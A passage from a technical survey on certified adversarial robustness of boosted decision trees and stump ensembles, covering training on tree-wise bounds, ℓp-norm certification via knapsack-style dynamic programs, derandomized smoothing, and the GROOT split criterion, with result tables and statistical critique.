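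With the exponential loss, the right-hand side splits into $\exp(-\tilde{G}(x,y))$ and a factor that depends only on the new tree. The first factor is the point's weight, as in ordinary boosting, but it is computed from the certified margin. A point with an ordinary margin of 2 and a certified margin of −1 gets a weight of 2.7 instead of 0.14, so it has much more influence on how the next tree is fitted, even though the ensemble already classifies it correctly.

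Once the tree is finished, the algorithm adds the tree's worst output for each training point to that point's $\tilde{G}$. To train the next tree, it therefore needs only this one stored number per point instead of all the earlier trees. The exact margin can't be updated this way, because a new tree can change the attacker's best perturbation and, with it, the outputs of the earlier trees.

### Growing one tree

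Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, so Andriushchenko and Hein grow each tree greedily from the root, as most tree algorithms do. At each node, they consider every training point that some allowed perturbation could send there. A candidate threshold divides these points into the same three groups as in Treant: those that always go left, those that always go right, and those the attacker can send either way.

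Let $u_L$ and $u_R$ be the outputs on the two sides. If $u_R$ is the higher one, the attacker sends every positive point within reach of the threshold to the left and every negative one to the right, whatever the exact outputs are. So once the algorithm assumes which side has the higher output, it knows where each point ends up. If $P_L$, $N_L$, $P_R$ and $N_R$ are the total weights of the positive and negative points on each side, the loss is

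$$P_L e^{-u_L} + N_L e^{u_L} + P_R e^{-u_R} + N_R e^{u_R},$$

which is smallest at

$$u_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P_L}{N_L}, \qquad u_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P_R}{N_R}.$$

If these values contradict the assumption, the best choice under that assumption is to give both sides the same output. The algorithm solves the problem under each assumption and keeps the better result.

The eight points from the discussion of the four-case score show the effect. One negative point lies just left of the threshold, one positive point lies just right of it, and the other six are out of the attacker's reach. All weights are 1, so the loss without a split is 8. Because the classes are perfectly separated, ordinary training pushes the outputs to their limits of −1 and 1. An attacker who swaps the two middle points then raises the loss to 7.6. Robust training counts those two points on the wrong sides and sets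 the outputs to −0.55 and 0.55, which gives a loss under attack of 6.9.

As the tree grows further, both children of a split receive the training points within ε of its threshold, because the attacker can move these points to either side. A training point can therefore count in many leaves of the same tree.

The algorithm tries the same $2n$ candidate thresholds per feature as for stumps. Here the list is complete, since earlier thresholds affect the loss only through $\tilde{G}$. In the worst case, training time grows with $n^2$, compared with $n \log n$ for XGBoost. The code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *provably-robust-boosting* (2019), describes an option to try only some of the thresholds. This option has no guarantee, but the documentation reports that trying a reasonable number of thresholds saves a lot of computation without reducing robust accuracy.

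### Pruning and shrinkage

While the tree grows, a point that can reach several leaves counts in each of them, but its loss in the finished tree depends only on the worst one. A split can therefore reduce the loss computed at its own node and still make the tree worse. It may lower the loss of points that the attacker would send to another branch anyway and raise the loss of a point that cannot reach a worse leaf, so only the increase affects the total. In the Treant example, an extra split raised the loss under attack from 3.7 to 3.75 this way.

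Treant prevents such splits with constraints on the leaf values. Andriushchenko and Hein instead grow the tree first and then prune it from the leaves upwards, using the bound on the whole tree's loss to decide which splits to remove. In the extreme case only the root split remains, which they say happens very rarely. This split is fitted to every training point, with no other branches to interfere, and it cannot raise the bound because outputs of zero would leave the bound unchanged. Every new tree therefore lowers the bound on the training loss, unless even the best stump cannot.

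Boosting usually adds only a fraction of each new tree, $\alpha f$ with α between 0 and 1, to reduce overfitting. This is called shrinkage, and the guarantee survives it. For a single training point, the bound is the largest value of $L(\tilde{G} + y u)$ over the outputs $u$ of all the leaves within reach. Each of these terms is convex in the leaf outputs, and so is their maximum. Let $B(u)$ be the sum of the bounds over all training points when the new tree has leaf outputs $u$. Then

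$$B(\alpha u) \;\le\; \alpha B(u) + (1-\alpha) B(0),$$

which is less than $B(0)$ whenever $B(u)$ is. In the eight-point example, $B(0) = 8$ and $B(u) = 6.93$. For α = 0.2 the inequality promises at most 7.79, and the actual value is 7.61. Andriushchenko and Hein used α = 0.2 on five datasets and 0.01 on the other three.

This guarantee covers only the training data, so the error on new data could still rise. In the documentation's example run on the breast-cancer dataset, the certified robust test error fell from 10.95% (15 of the 137 test cases) with one tree to 6.57% (nine cases) with 50 trees. The ordinary test error fell from four cases to one.

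### Results on eight datasets

Andriushchenko and Hein tested boosted trees of depth 4 on the same eight problems as the stumps, and limited their own models to 150 trees. To get exact robust errors, they changed the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues so that the solver only decides whether any change within ε alters the prediction, rather than finding the smallest change that does. This made it about a hundred times faster on average. The table gives errors in per cent, with exact robust errors in the middle four columns and the certified error of the trees trained on the bound in the last column.

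| Dataset | Test error, ordinary → bound | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four-case score | Tree-wise bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.7 → 0.7 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| diabetes | 22.7 → 27.3 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 3.4 → 6.9 | 41.6 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| MNIST 1 versus 5 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 90.7 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
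| MNIST 2 versus 6 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| sandals versus sneakers | 1.7 → 3.6 | 99.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| signs, 100 versus roadworks | 0.9 → 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| signs, 30 versus 70 | 14.2 → 13.8 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

Training on the bound gave the lowest exact robust error on every dataset. The average was 12.8%, compared with 17.4% for the four-case score, 21.5% for adversarial training and 61.9% for ordinary trees. On the dataset of 100 and roadworks signs, the four-case score and adversarial training both made the trees easier to fool than ordinary training did.

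However, the four-case trees had lower test error on unaltered data for five of the eight datasets. On diabetes, their error was 22.1%, against 27.3% for trees trained on the bound. So part of the difference in robust error reflects a different balance between accuracy and robustness. The loss functions also differed, as they did for the stumps, and so did the numbers of trees. For both pairs of digits, the best four-case model had 1,000 trees, while the models trained on the bound had 126 and 88.

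### Depth, and the dataset where stumps won

Andriushchenko and Hein also trained trees of depth 2 and 8 on the bound. The table compares the trees' exact robust errors, in per cent, with those of the stumps trained on the exact loss.

| Dataset | Stumps | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| diabetes | 31.8 | 36.4 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 22.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
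| MNIST 1 versus 5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| MNIST 2 versus 6 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| sandals versus sneakers | 10.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| signs, 100 versus roadworks | 6.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| signs, 30 versus 70 | 27.6 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 21.1 |

Increasing the tree depth from 2 to 4 reduced the robust error on all eight datasets, though on diabetes by only one patient. Increasing it again to 8 reduced the error on three datasets and raised it on four. The largest increase was on the signs for 100 and roadworks, where the robust error more than doubled. The ordinary test error also rose there, from 2.6% to 6.0%, so much of the increase came from ordinary misclassification. The models also differed in the limit on the number of trees, which was 300 at depth 2, 150 at depth 4 and 75 at depth 8. On all ten MNIST digits, greater depth kept reducing the robust error up to depth 30.

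Diabetes is the only dataset where the stumps beat trees of every depth. The stump model for it has only one threshold. Such a simple rule may have helped because only about 490 patients were left for training after the validation set was removed, but the test set is too small to show whether it did. The test set has 154 patients, so the error rates of 31.8% for the stump and 35.7% at depth 4 correspond to 49 and 55 patients.

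If the true error rate is $p$, the rate measured on $n$ independent test points has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.357$ and $n = 154$, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, as large as the difference between the two models. A 95% confidence interval for the trees runs from about 29% to 44%. Both models were tested on the same patients, so counting the patients on whom they disagree would give a sharper comparison, but the published figures do not include this number.

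The main result on breast-cancer, 6.6% against 13.1%, has the same weakness. The rates correspond to 9 and 18 of 137 cases, with standard errors of 2.1 and 2.9 points. If they came from separate samples, they would differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. The larger datasets give stronger evidence. On the 1,990 images of 2s and 6s, the difference between 3.8% and 6.9% is more than four standard errors. On cod-rna, with 271,617 test points, the standard error is below 0.1 points. These calculations don't cover variation between training runs, and the comparison reports only one model per method and dataset.

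### Why the bound becomes tight

For the depth-4 trees trained on the bound, the certified error was at most 0.5 points above the exact robust error, and the two were equal on three datasets. The largest gap, on the signs for 30 and 70, was about five images out of 930. At depth 8 the largest gap was 0.9 points. Computing the certified error was 343 to 1,581 times faster than running the solver. For the 2s and 6s it took a tenth of a second instead of 2.6 minutes, and for cod-rna 3.5 seconds instead of 32 minutes.

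Ordinary trees of depth 4 had an average gap of 3.7 points. Their largest gap was 10.4 points, on 2 versus 6, but this may be too high because the exact error used to compute it, 89.6%, is identical to the error under Andriushchenko and Hein's own attack. On 1 versus 5, the same attack found errors on only 59.1% of the images, while the exact figure was 90.7%. The paper's main results list the attack's 37.6% as the exact error of ordinary trees on cod-rna, where the appendix gives 41.6%. If the same mistake was made on 2 versus 6, the true gap is smaller. Other ordinary models without this problem also had gaps above ten points, with 12.3 points on cod-rna at depth 8 and 10.5 points on 1 versus 5 at depth 2.

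The experiments show that the gap closes but do not test why. One plausible reason, as with the stumps, is that the training loss penalises a loose bound. A tree that counteracts earlier trees on the same feature loosens the bound, so it would have to bring a large benefit elsewhere to be worth adding.

The position of the thresholds is a second possible reason. Features run from 0 to 1, so if a threshold lies above 1 − ε, the attacker can push every point on its right-hand side across it. A threshold below ε has the same problem on its left. Such splits give no protection, and robust training mostly avoids them. On the MNIST pairs, where ε is 0.3, nearly all the thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Most pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so the attacker cannot push them across these thresholds. If the attacker cannot push a point across any threshold in a tree, the point stays in the same leaf, and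 if this holds for every tree, the bound equals the ordinary margin.

The adversarially trained trees also had small gaps, at most 0.8 points at depth 4, although their training never used the bound. This fits the threshold explanation, since adversarial training also moved many thresholds away from 0 and 1. But the size of these ensembles could also explain their small gaps, since they had only one to 40 trees and the bound is always exact for a single tree. Size cannot explain the small gaps of the digit models trained on the bound, because they had more trees than the ordinary digit models.

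A small gap between error rates means only that the bound and the true margin nearly always have the same sign at the ε used in training. The bound may still be far from the true margin for individual points. At a larger ε, perturbations can cross more thresholds, and the bound may become loose again. Later researchers removed this uncertainty by building ensembles whose structure makes the bound exact.

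### Why adversarial training did worse

For neural networks, adversarial training usually gives lower error under attack than provable training, and much lower ordinary test error. For boosted trees, provable training gave lower robust error than adversarial training on all eight datasets and lower ordinary test error on five.

Andriushchenko and Hein explain the difference by whether each method minimises a lower or an upper bound on the robust loss. Adversarial training uses the loss at whatever perturbation the search finds, which is never above the robust loss, so making it small can still leave the robust loss high. Training on the bound minimises a number that is never below the robust loss, so a low value guarantees a low robust loss on the training points.

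The size of the error in estimating the worst-case loss matters as well as its direction. Upper bounds for neural networks are often loose, and Andriushchenko and Hein suspect that training on them restricts the networks too much, but attacks on networks can follow gradients. For trees, the bound is nearly exact, while the attack used in training was a random search. In each training round, the search started from the previous round's result and made ten attempts. Each attempt moved a random selection of features to the limits of the allowed box and kept the change if the margin fell.

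This search missed many successful attacks. Even with 20 tries, it fooled the adversarially trained breast-cancer model on 19.7% of test cases, while the exact robust error was 27.0%. For the depth-8 model trained on the signs for 100 and roadworks, it found an error of 6.1%, while the exact figure was 13.3%. On the depth-4 trees trained on the bound, the search came within 0.3 points of the exact error in every case.

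A stronger attack might therefore make adversarial training more competitive, but later trees would still be unable to correct the thresholds of earlier ones, a problem that Chen and colleagues point out. Half of the training data in each round also consisted of unaltered points, so training put less weight on robustness. No experiment in the paper varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

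## Other norms and smoothed stump ensembles (2020–2022)

The guarantees so far cover an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε. Other attackers, such as spammers, may be able to rewrite a few features completely but not change the rest, and a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations can be fragile against them. In their 2020 paper on ℓp norms, Wang and colleagues trained stumps on the breast-cancer data with Andriushchenko and Hein's method at ε = 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker at that radius could make the ensemble wrong on 10.9% of the test cases, while an ℓ1 attacker, who could divide a total change of 1.0 among the features, could make it wrong on 99.3%.

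### One budget for all the features

For a finite $p$ above zero, a limit of ε on the ℓp size of a perturbation means that

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} |\delta_k|^p \le \varepsilon^p.$$

The features share one budget, so the worst case for stumps no longer separates into one search per feature, as it did under ℓ∞.

An example with three stumps on three features shows the difference. The input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with label +1, and its margin before any perturbation is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2.

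| Stump | Feature | Threshold | Output below | Output from the threshold upwards | Change needed to cross | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | 0.9 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | $x_2$ | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | $x_3$ | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 0.6. Crossing stump A's threshold reduces the margin most per unit of change, by 2.5, but leaves only 0.2 of the budget, which is too little to cross B's or C's. The margin would still be 0.2, so the prediction would look safe. Crossing both B and C instead uses exactly 0.6 and lowers the margin to −0.1. Starting with the stump that gives the largest reduction per unit of change therefore gives the wrong answer, and the attacker has to consider combinations.

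This is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with given weights and values to maximize total value without exceeding a weight limit. Wang and colleagues proved that any knapsack problem can be written in this form. Suppose there are $T$ items with weights $w_i$ and values $v_i$, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most $C$ and is worth at least $D$. Each item gets its own feature and one stump, which returns $D/T$ below its threshold and $D/T - v_i$ at or above it. The threshold lies $w_i^{1/p}$ above the input's value for that feature, and $\varepsilon = C^{1/p}$. The unaltered score is $D$. The attacker can cross a set of thresholds exactly when the matching items weigh at most $C$, and the score falls to zero or below exactly when they are worth at least $D$. Since knapsack is NP-complete, so is deciding whether an attacker can break a stump ensemble under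 any such limit.

No two stumps in this construction share a feature, so moving thresholds on the same feature further apart cannot remove the difficulty. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reaches the same conclusion from a related problem, which asks whether any subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total.

The ℓ0 case, where the attacker may change $K$ features by any amount, is easy again because every changed feature counts equally toward the limit. The exact check computes the largest loss of margin that each feature can cause and subtracts the $K$ largest losses from the margin. In the example, changing one feature leaves a margin of 0.2 and changing two leaves −0.5. Wang and colleagues applied this check to ensembles of 20 stumps trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing a single feature could cause an error on 4.5% of the images of 1s and 5s and 26.4% of the 2s and 6s,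 but on 95.6% of the breast-cancer cases and every diabetes case. The tabular models probably depend on very few features, like Andriushchenko and Hein's one-threshold diabetes model.

### A dynamic program for the shared budget

Knapsack problems are hard only when the weights and values need many digits. If every cost is a whole number of small steps, a table gives the answer quickly. For an ℓ1 attacker, let $D(b, j)$ be the lowest margin the attacker can reach by spending at most $b$ on the first $j$ features, counting only the stumps on those features. Let $C(s, j)$ be the lowest contribution of feature $j$ when it moves by at most $s$. Then

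$$D(b, j) = \min_{0 \le s \le b} \big[\, D(b - s,\, j-1) + C(s, j) \,\big].$$

For the three stumps, some of the entries are:

| Budget | After $x_1$ | After $x_2$ | After $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last entry is the sum of −0.3, from using a budget of 0.3 on $x_3$, and 0.2, the entry for a budget of 0.3 on the first two features.

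Distances to thresholds seldom fall exactly on a grid, so Wang and colleagues round in the attacker's favour, counting a change as using up to one step less of the budget than it does. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin, which can fail to certify a safe input if the grid is too coarse. At a budget of 0.55, the attacker can cross only stump A, and the true worst-case margin is 0.2. With steps of 0.25, the program also allows the attacker to cross B, which actually requires a budget of 0.7, and returns −0.5. With steps of 0.01, it returns 0.2.

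The bound was nearly exact on trained models. For 20-stump ensembles on five datasets, the certified ℓ1 error was never more than 0.1 points above the exact error computed by a mixed-integer program, and the dynamic program was 40 to 120 times faster.

### Trees and training under a shared budget

A single tree is still easy to check. For each leaf, the verifier only has to apply the chosen norm to the changes needed to reach it, instead of taking the largest change.

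Sums of trees need an extra step because the set of allowed perturbations is no longer a box. For an input at (0, 0) and an ℓ1 budget of 1, an attacker can reach either a leaf where $x_1 > 0.6$ or one where $x_2 > 0.6$. The two leaves overlap, but reaching both at once takes a total change of more than 1.2. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the multi-level algorithm of Chen and colleagues to also measure the distance from the input to every merged box. On ensembles of 20 trees, the certified ℓ1 error equalled the exact error on four datasets and was 0.2 points higher on the fifth.

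To train each new stump, Wang and colleagues run the dynamic program on every feature except the one the stump would split. The bound on each point's margin is then the smaller of two expressions, one for each side of the split, and both are linear in the new weights. The training loss is therefore convex in those weights, as it was under ℓ∞, and the same search finds them. The training radius has to grow gradually, because starting at full size made it harder for later stumps to exploit the way the features share the budget.

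In a deeper tree, each threshold an attacker crosses uses up part of the budget, leaving less for the thresholds below it. The earlier trees are accounted for with the tree-wise bound, which is much looser here than under ℓ∞. If all the trees use different features, an ℓ∞ attacker can attack each one separately, so the bound is exact. An ℓ1 attacker has to divide the budget among those trees, but the bound allows the full budget for each. For the three stumps at a budget of 0.6, it gives −1.1 instead of −0.1.

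Training against the same norm as the attack lowered the robust error but raised the ordinary error. On the digits 2 and 6, with an ℓ1 budget of 1.0, the exact robust error was 44.2% after ℓ∞ training and 33.5% after ℓ1 training, while the ordinary error rose from 3.9% to 7.7%. The ℓ1-trained stumps were also less robust to ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3, with an error of 15.3% compared with 8.7% for the ℓ∞-trained stumps.

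Trees did worse than stumps. On sandals and sneakers, with a budget of 0.5, the verified error was 65.2% for trees and 32.2% for stumps. Under ℓ∞, trees had usually beaten stumps. But Wang and colleagues compared five trees, trained on a sample of 5,000 images, with 40 stumps trained on the full set, so the result is weak evidence of what larger tree ensembles could do.

### Why stumps make smoothing exact

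Randomised smoothing turns a classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the input and returns the class the original predicts most often. If that class is likely enough, small changes to the input provably cannot alter the new classifier's answer.

The ℓ1 version of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose the noise on each feature is uniform between −λ and λ, and the original classifier returns the winning class with probability $p$. The noisy inputs fill a box with sides of length 2λ. If the attacker moves the centre by δ, the share of the box that no longer overlaps the old one is at most $\|\delta\|_1 / 2\lambda$, so $p$ can fall by no more than that. The winning class keeps more than half of the probability for every perturbation smaller than

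$$R = 2\lambda\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the ℓ2 radius is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For most classifiers, there is no known way to compute $p$ exactly, so it is estimated by running the classifier on many noisy copies of each input, typically 100,000. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time this takes as the method's main weakness. The guarantee is also only statistical, because an unlucky sample can produce a certified radius that is too large.

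In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) compute $p$ without sampling. The features share the attacker's budget, but the noise is independent across features, so the calculation again separates by feature. They group the stumps by feature, as in the exact ℓ∞ check. Each group's output depends on which thresholds the noisy value lies between, and the noise distribution gives the probability of each case.

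Take the three stumps again, with λ = 0.5. Each noisy feature is then uniform between 0 and 1. It crosses A's threshold with probability 0.1 and B's or C's with probability 0.2 each. The score stays positive as long as at most one of the three crosses, so

$$p = 0.576 + 0.064 + 0.144 + 0.144 = 0.928,$$

and the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.428.

With hundreds of features there are far too many combinations to list. Horváth and colleagues therefore round the stumps' outputs to a grid of 100 values, so that many combinations lead to the same total, and build up the distribution of the total one feature at a time. If feature $i$ contributes the value $v$ with probability $q_i(v)$, then

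$$P_i(t) = \sum_{v} q_i(v)\, P_{i-1}(t - v).$$

This table resembles the one for the knapsack problem, but it uses totals instead of budgets and a weighted sum instead of the minimum. Computing it takes less than a millisecond per image on the digits 1 and 5.

Exact probabilities matter most for large ℓ2 radii. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p$ is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. For the same ensemble on 1 versus 5, sampling certified 78.1% of the images at radius 1.5, and the exact calculation certified 79.0%. At radius 2.0, sampling certified none and the exact calculation certified 65.3%. Under ℓ1 the two methods differed very little, because a small error in $p$ changes the ℓ1 radius only slightly.

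The probability is exact, but the certified radius can be too small because the theorem uses no information about the classifier except $p$. In the three-stump example, an attacker would need an ℓ1 change of about 0.95 to alter the smoothed prediction, more than twice the certified radius.

### Training for noise

A smoothed classifier works well only if the original classifier gives the right answer on noisy inputs. On the breast-cancer dataset with σ = 1, stumps trained on clean data were 26.3% accurate after smoothing, so Horváth and colleagues train on the noise distribution. If a point falls to the left of a threshold with probability 0.8, it counts as 0.8 of a point on the left and 0.2 on the right, instead of fully on the worse side as in ℓ∞ training. The best output for each side is the share of positive points there, using these fractional counts, and the best threshold separates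 the classes most cleanly by an entropy measure. Horváth and colleagues prove that these choices maximise the likelihood of the training labels under noise. Models trained on randomly drawn noisy copies come close at small radii, but at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 they certified 8.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for models trained on the exact distribution.

The basic ensemble has one such stump per feature, all with equal weight, and leaves out features that separate the classes poorly. Two boosting methods then aim at a chosen radius:

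- The first adapts gradient boosting. A point has a certificate at radius $r$ if the ensemble's output is on the right side of the decision threshold for a large enough share of the noise. The method looks at the output at that percentile, measures how far it is from the true label, and fits the next stump to the difference.
- The second adapts AdaBoost and trains 20 stump ensembles in turn, giving more weight to points that the latest one fails to certify. The final classifier is a weighted vote of the smoothed ensembles. Its radius is the largest at which ensembles with more than half of the total weight all have certificates.

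### Certified accuracy against the earlier methods

The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. The ℓ∞-trained stumps use Andriushchenko and Hein's method. The figures for these stumps come from experiments by Wang and colleagues, who reported no ℓ2 results for diabetes.

| Dataset | Norm, radius | ℓ∞ training (2019) | ℓ1 or ℓ2 training (2020) | Smoothed, no boosting | Smoothed, boosted |
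|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | ℓ1, 1.0 | 95.6 / 0.7 | 98.5 / 64.2 | 100.0 / 81.0 | 100.0 / 83.9 |
| diabetes | ℓ1, 0.05 | 70.8 / 64.9 | 72.7 / 68.2 | 76.0 / 69.5 | 77.9 / 72.1 |
| sandals versus sneakers | ℓ1, 0.5 | 90.8 / 43.0 | 87.6 / 67.8 | 85.8 / 83.3 | 87.2 / 84.2 |
| MNIST 1 versus 5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | 98.7 / 82.5 | 95.5 / 83.8 | 96.6 / 94.1 | 99.3 / 98.1 |
| MNIST 2 versus 6 | ℓ1, 1.0 | 96.1 / 55.8 | 92.3 / 66.5 | 96.3 / 93.9 | 96.6 / 94.1 |
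| breast-cancer | ℓ2, 0.7 | 95.6 / 0.7 | 91.2 / 60.6 | 100.0 / 75.2 | 100.0 / 82.5 |
| diabetes | ℓ2, 0.05 | – | – | 77.3 / 68.2 | 79.9 / 71.4 |
| sandals versus sneakers | ℓ2, 0.4 | 90.8 / 19.0 | 85.5 / 50.5 | 86.8 / 81.2 | 91.0 / 84.5 |
| MNIST 1 versus 5 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 98.7 / 33.6 | 95.6 / 63.4 | 95.8 / 91.6 | 99.2 / 96.3 |
| MNIST 2 versus 6 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 96.1 / 14.5 | 86.3 / 23.0 | 96.3 / 89.6 | 96.3 / 89.6 |

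(For the shoes under ℓ2, Horváth and colleagues list the 2020 method at 75.5% and 51.5%. The table uses Wang and colleagues' own figures.)

The smoothed ensembles have the highest certified accuracy in every row, and boosting them adds as much as 7.3 points. Wang and colleagues measured their ℓ1 errors exactly, so the improvement under ℓ1 cannot come from a tighter check, and the smoothed classifiers must be more robust on those test sets. Their size may be part of the reason, since the 2020 ensembles had 20 or 40 stumps and the smoothed ensemble for 2 versus 6 had more than 500.

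The breast-cancer results are higher than they should be. When Horváth and colleagues repeated the unboosted experiment on five different splits of the data, the average clean accuracy was 95.2% instead of 100%, and the average certified ℓ1 accuracy at radius 1.0 was 72.8% instead of 81.0%. On the digits, the averages were within about one percentage point of the values in the table.

None of these radii comes close to the ℓ∞ guarantees for the digits. An ℓ2 budget of 0.8 lets an attacker change one pixel by 0.8, or all 784 pixels by only 0.029 each. The ℓ∞ certificates covered changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel at once.

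### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

These guarantees don't cover the original stumps when they are deployed without the noise calculation, and the original ensemble may not even be usable as a classifier. With uniform noise of λ = 2 on the digits 2 and 6, training put every threshold below −1 or above 1.9, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. Without noise, all the images therefore lie on the same side of each threshold, and the ensemble gives them all the same class, while the smoothed classifier gets 96.2% of them right.

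It can do so because noise carries bright and dark pixels across a distant threshold at different rates. If the threshold is at 2, a pixel of brightness $x$ crosses it with probability $x/4$. The stump's average output therefore changes linearly with brightness instead of jumping at the threshold, and a smoothed ensemble of many such stumps probably behaves much like a linear classifier. Each pixel has only a slight influence, which suits an ℓ1 limit. With λ = 8, Horváth and colleagues certified 87% of the 1s and 5s at an ℓ1 radius of 4, which is large enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

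Smoothing reduced clean accuracy on the shoes dataset from 95.0% for ordinary training to between 85.8% and 91.0%, but not on the other datasets once the ensembles were boosted. It also makes stump ensembles less transparent, because one graph per feature no longer describes the whole model. The smoothed classifier depends on the probability that a noisy sum exceeds a threshold, and each feature's effect on that probability depends on the values of the others.

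### Categories and numbers together

Many tables mix numerical features with categorical ones, such as occupation or marital status, for which a small change has no meaning. Horváth and colleagues let the attacker change the numerical features within an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget and, separately, replace the values of up to $r_0$ categorical features. They add noise only to the numerical features. For each categorical feature, they compute the effect of the most harmful replacement. They then add up the $r_0$ worst effects, using the same sorting argument that makes the ℓ0 check easy, and shift the whole output distribution by that total. The shifted distribution gives $p$ and the radius as before.

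Results on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, are reported as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Each numerical feature is in units of its standard deviation.

| Categories the attacker may change | No numerical change | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
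| 1 | 66.0 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 37.5 | 21.5 |

A model that used only the numerical features reached 42.4% at radius 0.5, so the categories help a lot if the attacker cannot change them. But a classifier that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50% at every radius. By that standard, the guarantee has little value once the attacker can change two categories. On a dataset of credit risks, changing a single category reduced the certified figure to 52.7%, even with no numerical change.

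Later work has extended joint certificates to other classifiers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests its method on the same census data with a linear model. With no category changed, the method certifies over 30% of cases up to an ℓ2 radius of 1.9. With two changed, it certifies none beyond 0.75, where the stumps of Horváth and colleagues still certified about 19%, in ordinary rather than balanced accuracy. The linear model does better than the stumps when no category is changed and worse when two are, though different noise levels may account for some of the difference.

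The exact calculation also works for deeper trees if no two trees use the same feature, because the trees' outputs are then independent. Ordinary boosted ensembles reuse features constantly, so smoothing them still requires sampling. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 74% for an XGBoost model and 80% for a LightGBM model, on different traffic datasets and without training on noise. It also describes tree ensembles trained without noise as unstable under it, with many inputs on which the smoothed classifier gives no answer, so these two may be favourable cases. Horváth and colleagues consider the restriction to stumps unimportant in practice because trees did worse under ℓp attacks in the 2020 comparison, but the tree ensembles in that comparison had at most five trees.

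## Faster and optimal training of robust trees (2021–2025)

The ℓ∞ training methods of 2019 traded off speed and correctness. The four-case score was fast but could miss the worst attack, while Treant and training on the tree-wise bound took time quadratic in the number of training points. Later researchers looked for worst cases that could be computed quickly, and studied how far a tree grown one split at a time falls short of the best possible tree.

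### A formula for the worst split

GROOT, an algorithm by Vos and Verwer, scores each split by its worst case, as Chen and colleagues did, but uses a formula instead of four cases. It measures splits by Gini impurity. For a group of $N_0$ negative and $N_1$ positive points, this is

$$G = \frac{2 N_0 N_1}{(N_0+N_1)^2},$$

which is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and lower is better.

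Suppose that $L_0$ negative and $L_1$ positive points must go left, and that the attacker sends another $y$ negative and $x$ positive points there. Vos and Verwer prove that the score is concave in $x$ and $y$ and that it peaks wherever

$$\frac{L_0 + y}{L_1 + x} = \frac{N_0}{N_1},$$

with $N_0$ and $N_1$ now counting all the points at the node. Both sides then have the same mix of classes, so the split reveals nothing about the label. The equation describes a line. GROOT takes the point on it that is nearest to the current arrangement and rounds to whole numbers, which takes the same few steps however many points can move.

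In the earlier eight-point example, where both movable points lie just right of the threshold, this finds the attack that the four cases miss. The positive point moves left and the negative one stays, which gives an impurity of 0.375, compared with only 0.2 from the four cases.

The formula can also miss the worst case when the attacker cannot reach the line, because the 2020 version of GROOT then clips $x$ and $y$ separately to the allowed range. For example, suppose eight negative points lie to the left of a threshold and two positive points to the right, and the attacker can move two of the negative points and one positive point across it. Moving all three gives an impurity of 0.305, close to the unsplit node's 0.32. Clipping moves only the positive point, which gives 0.178. The four-case score would get this example right, because one of its cases moves every point the attacker can reach.

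For each training value, GROOT tries thresholds at the value itself and at ε on either side of it, so $n$ points give at most $3n$ candidates per feature. Sorting them dominates the running time, which grows with $n \log n$, as in ordinary tree training. After choosing a split, the algorithm matches the worst case by moving randomly chosen points across it from among those an attacker could move. Each point then continues into only one child, whereas the 2019 training on the tree-wise bound counted points that could cross the split in both children. GROOT can therefore label a leaf without counting some of the training points that an attacker could send there.

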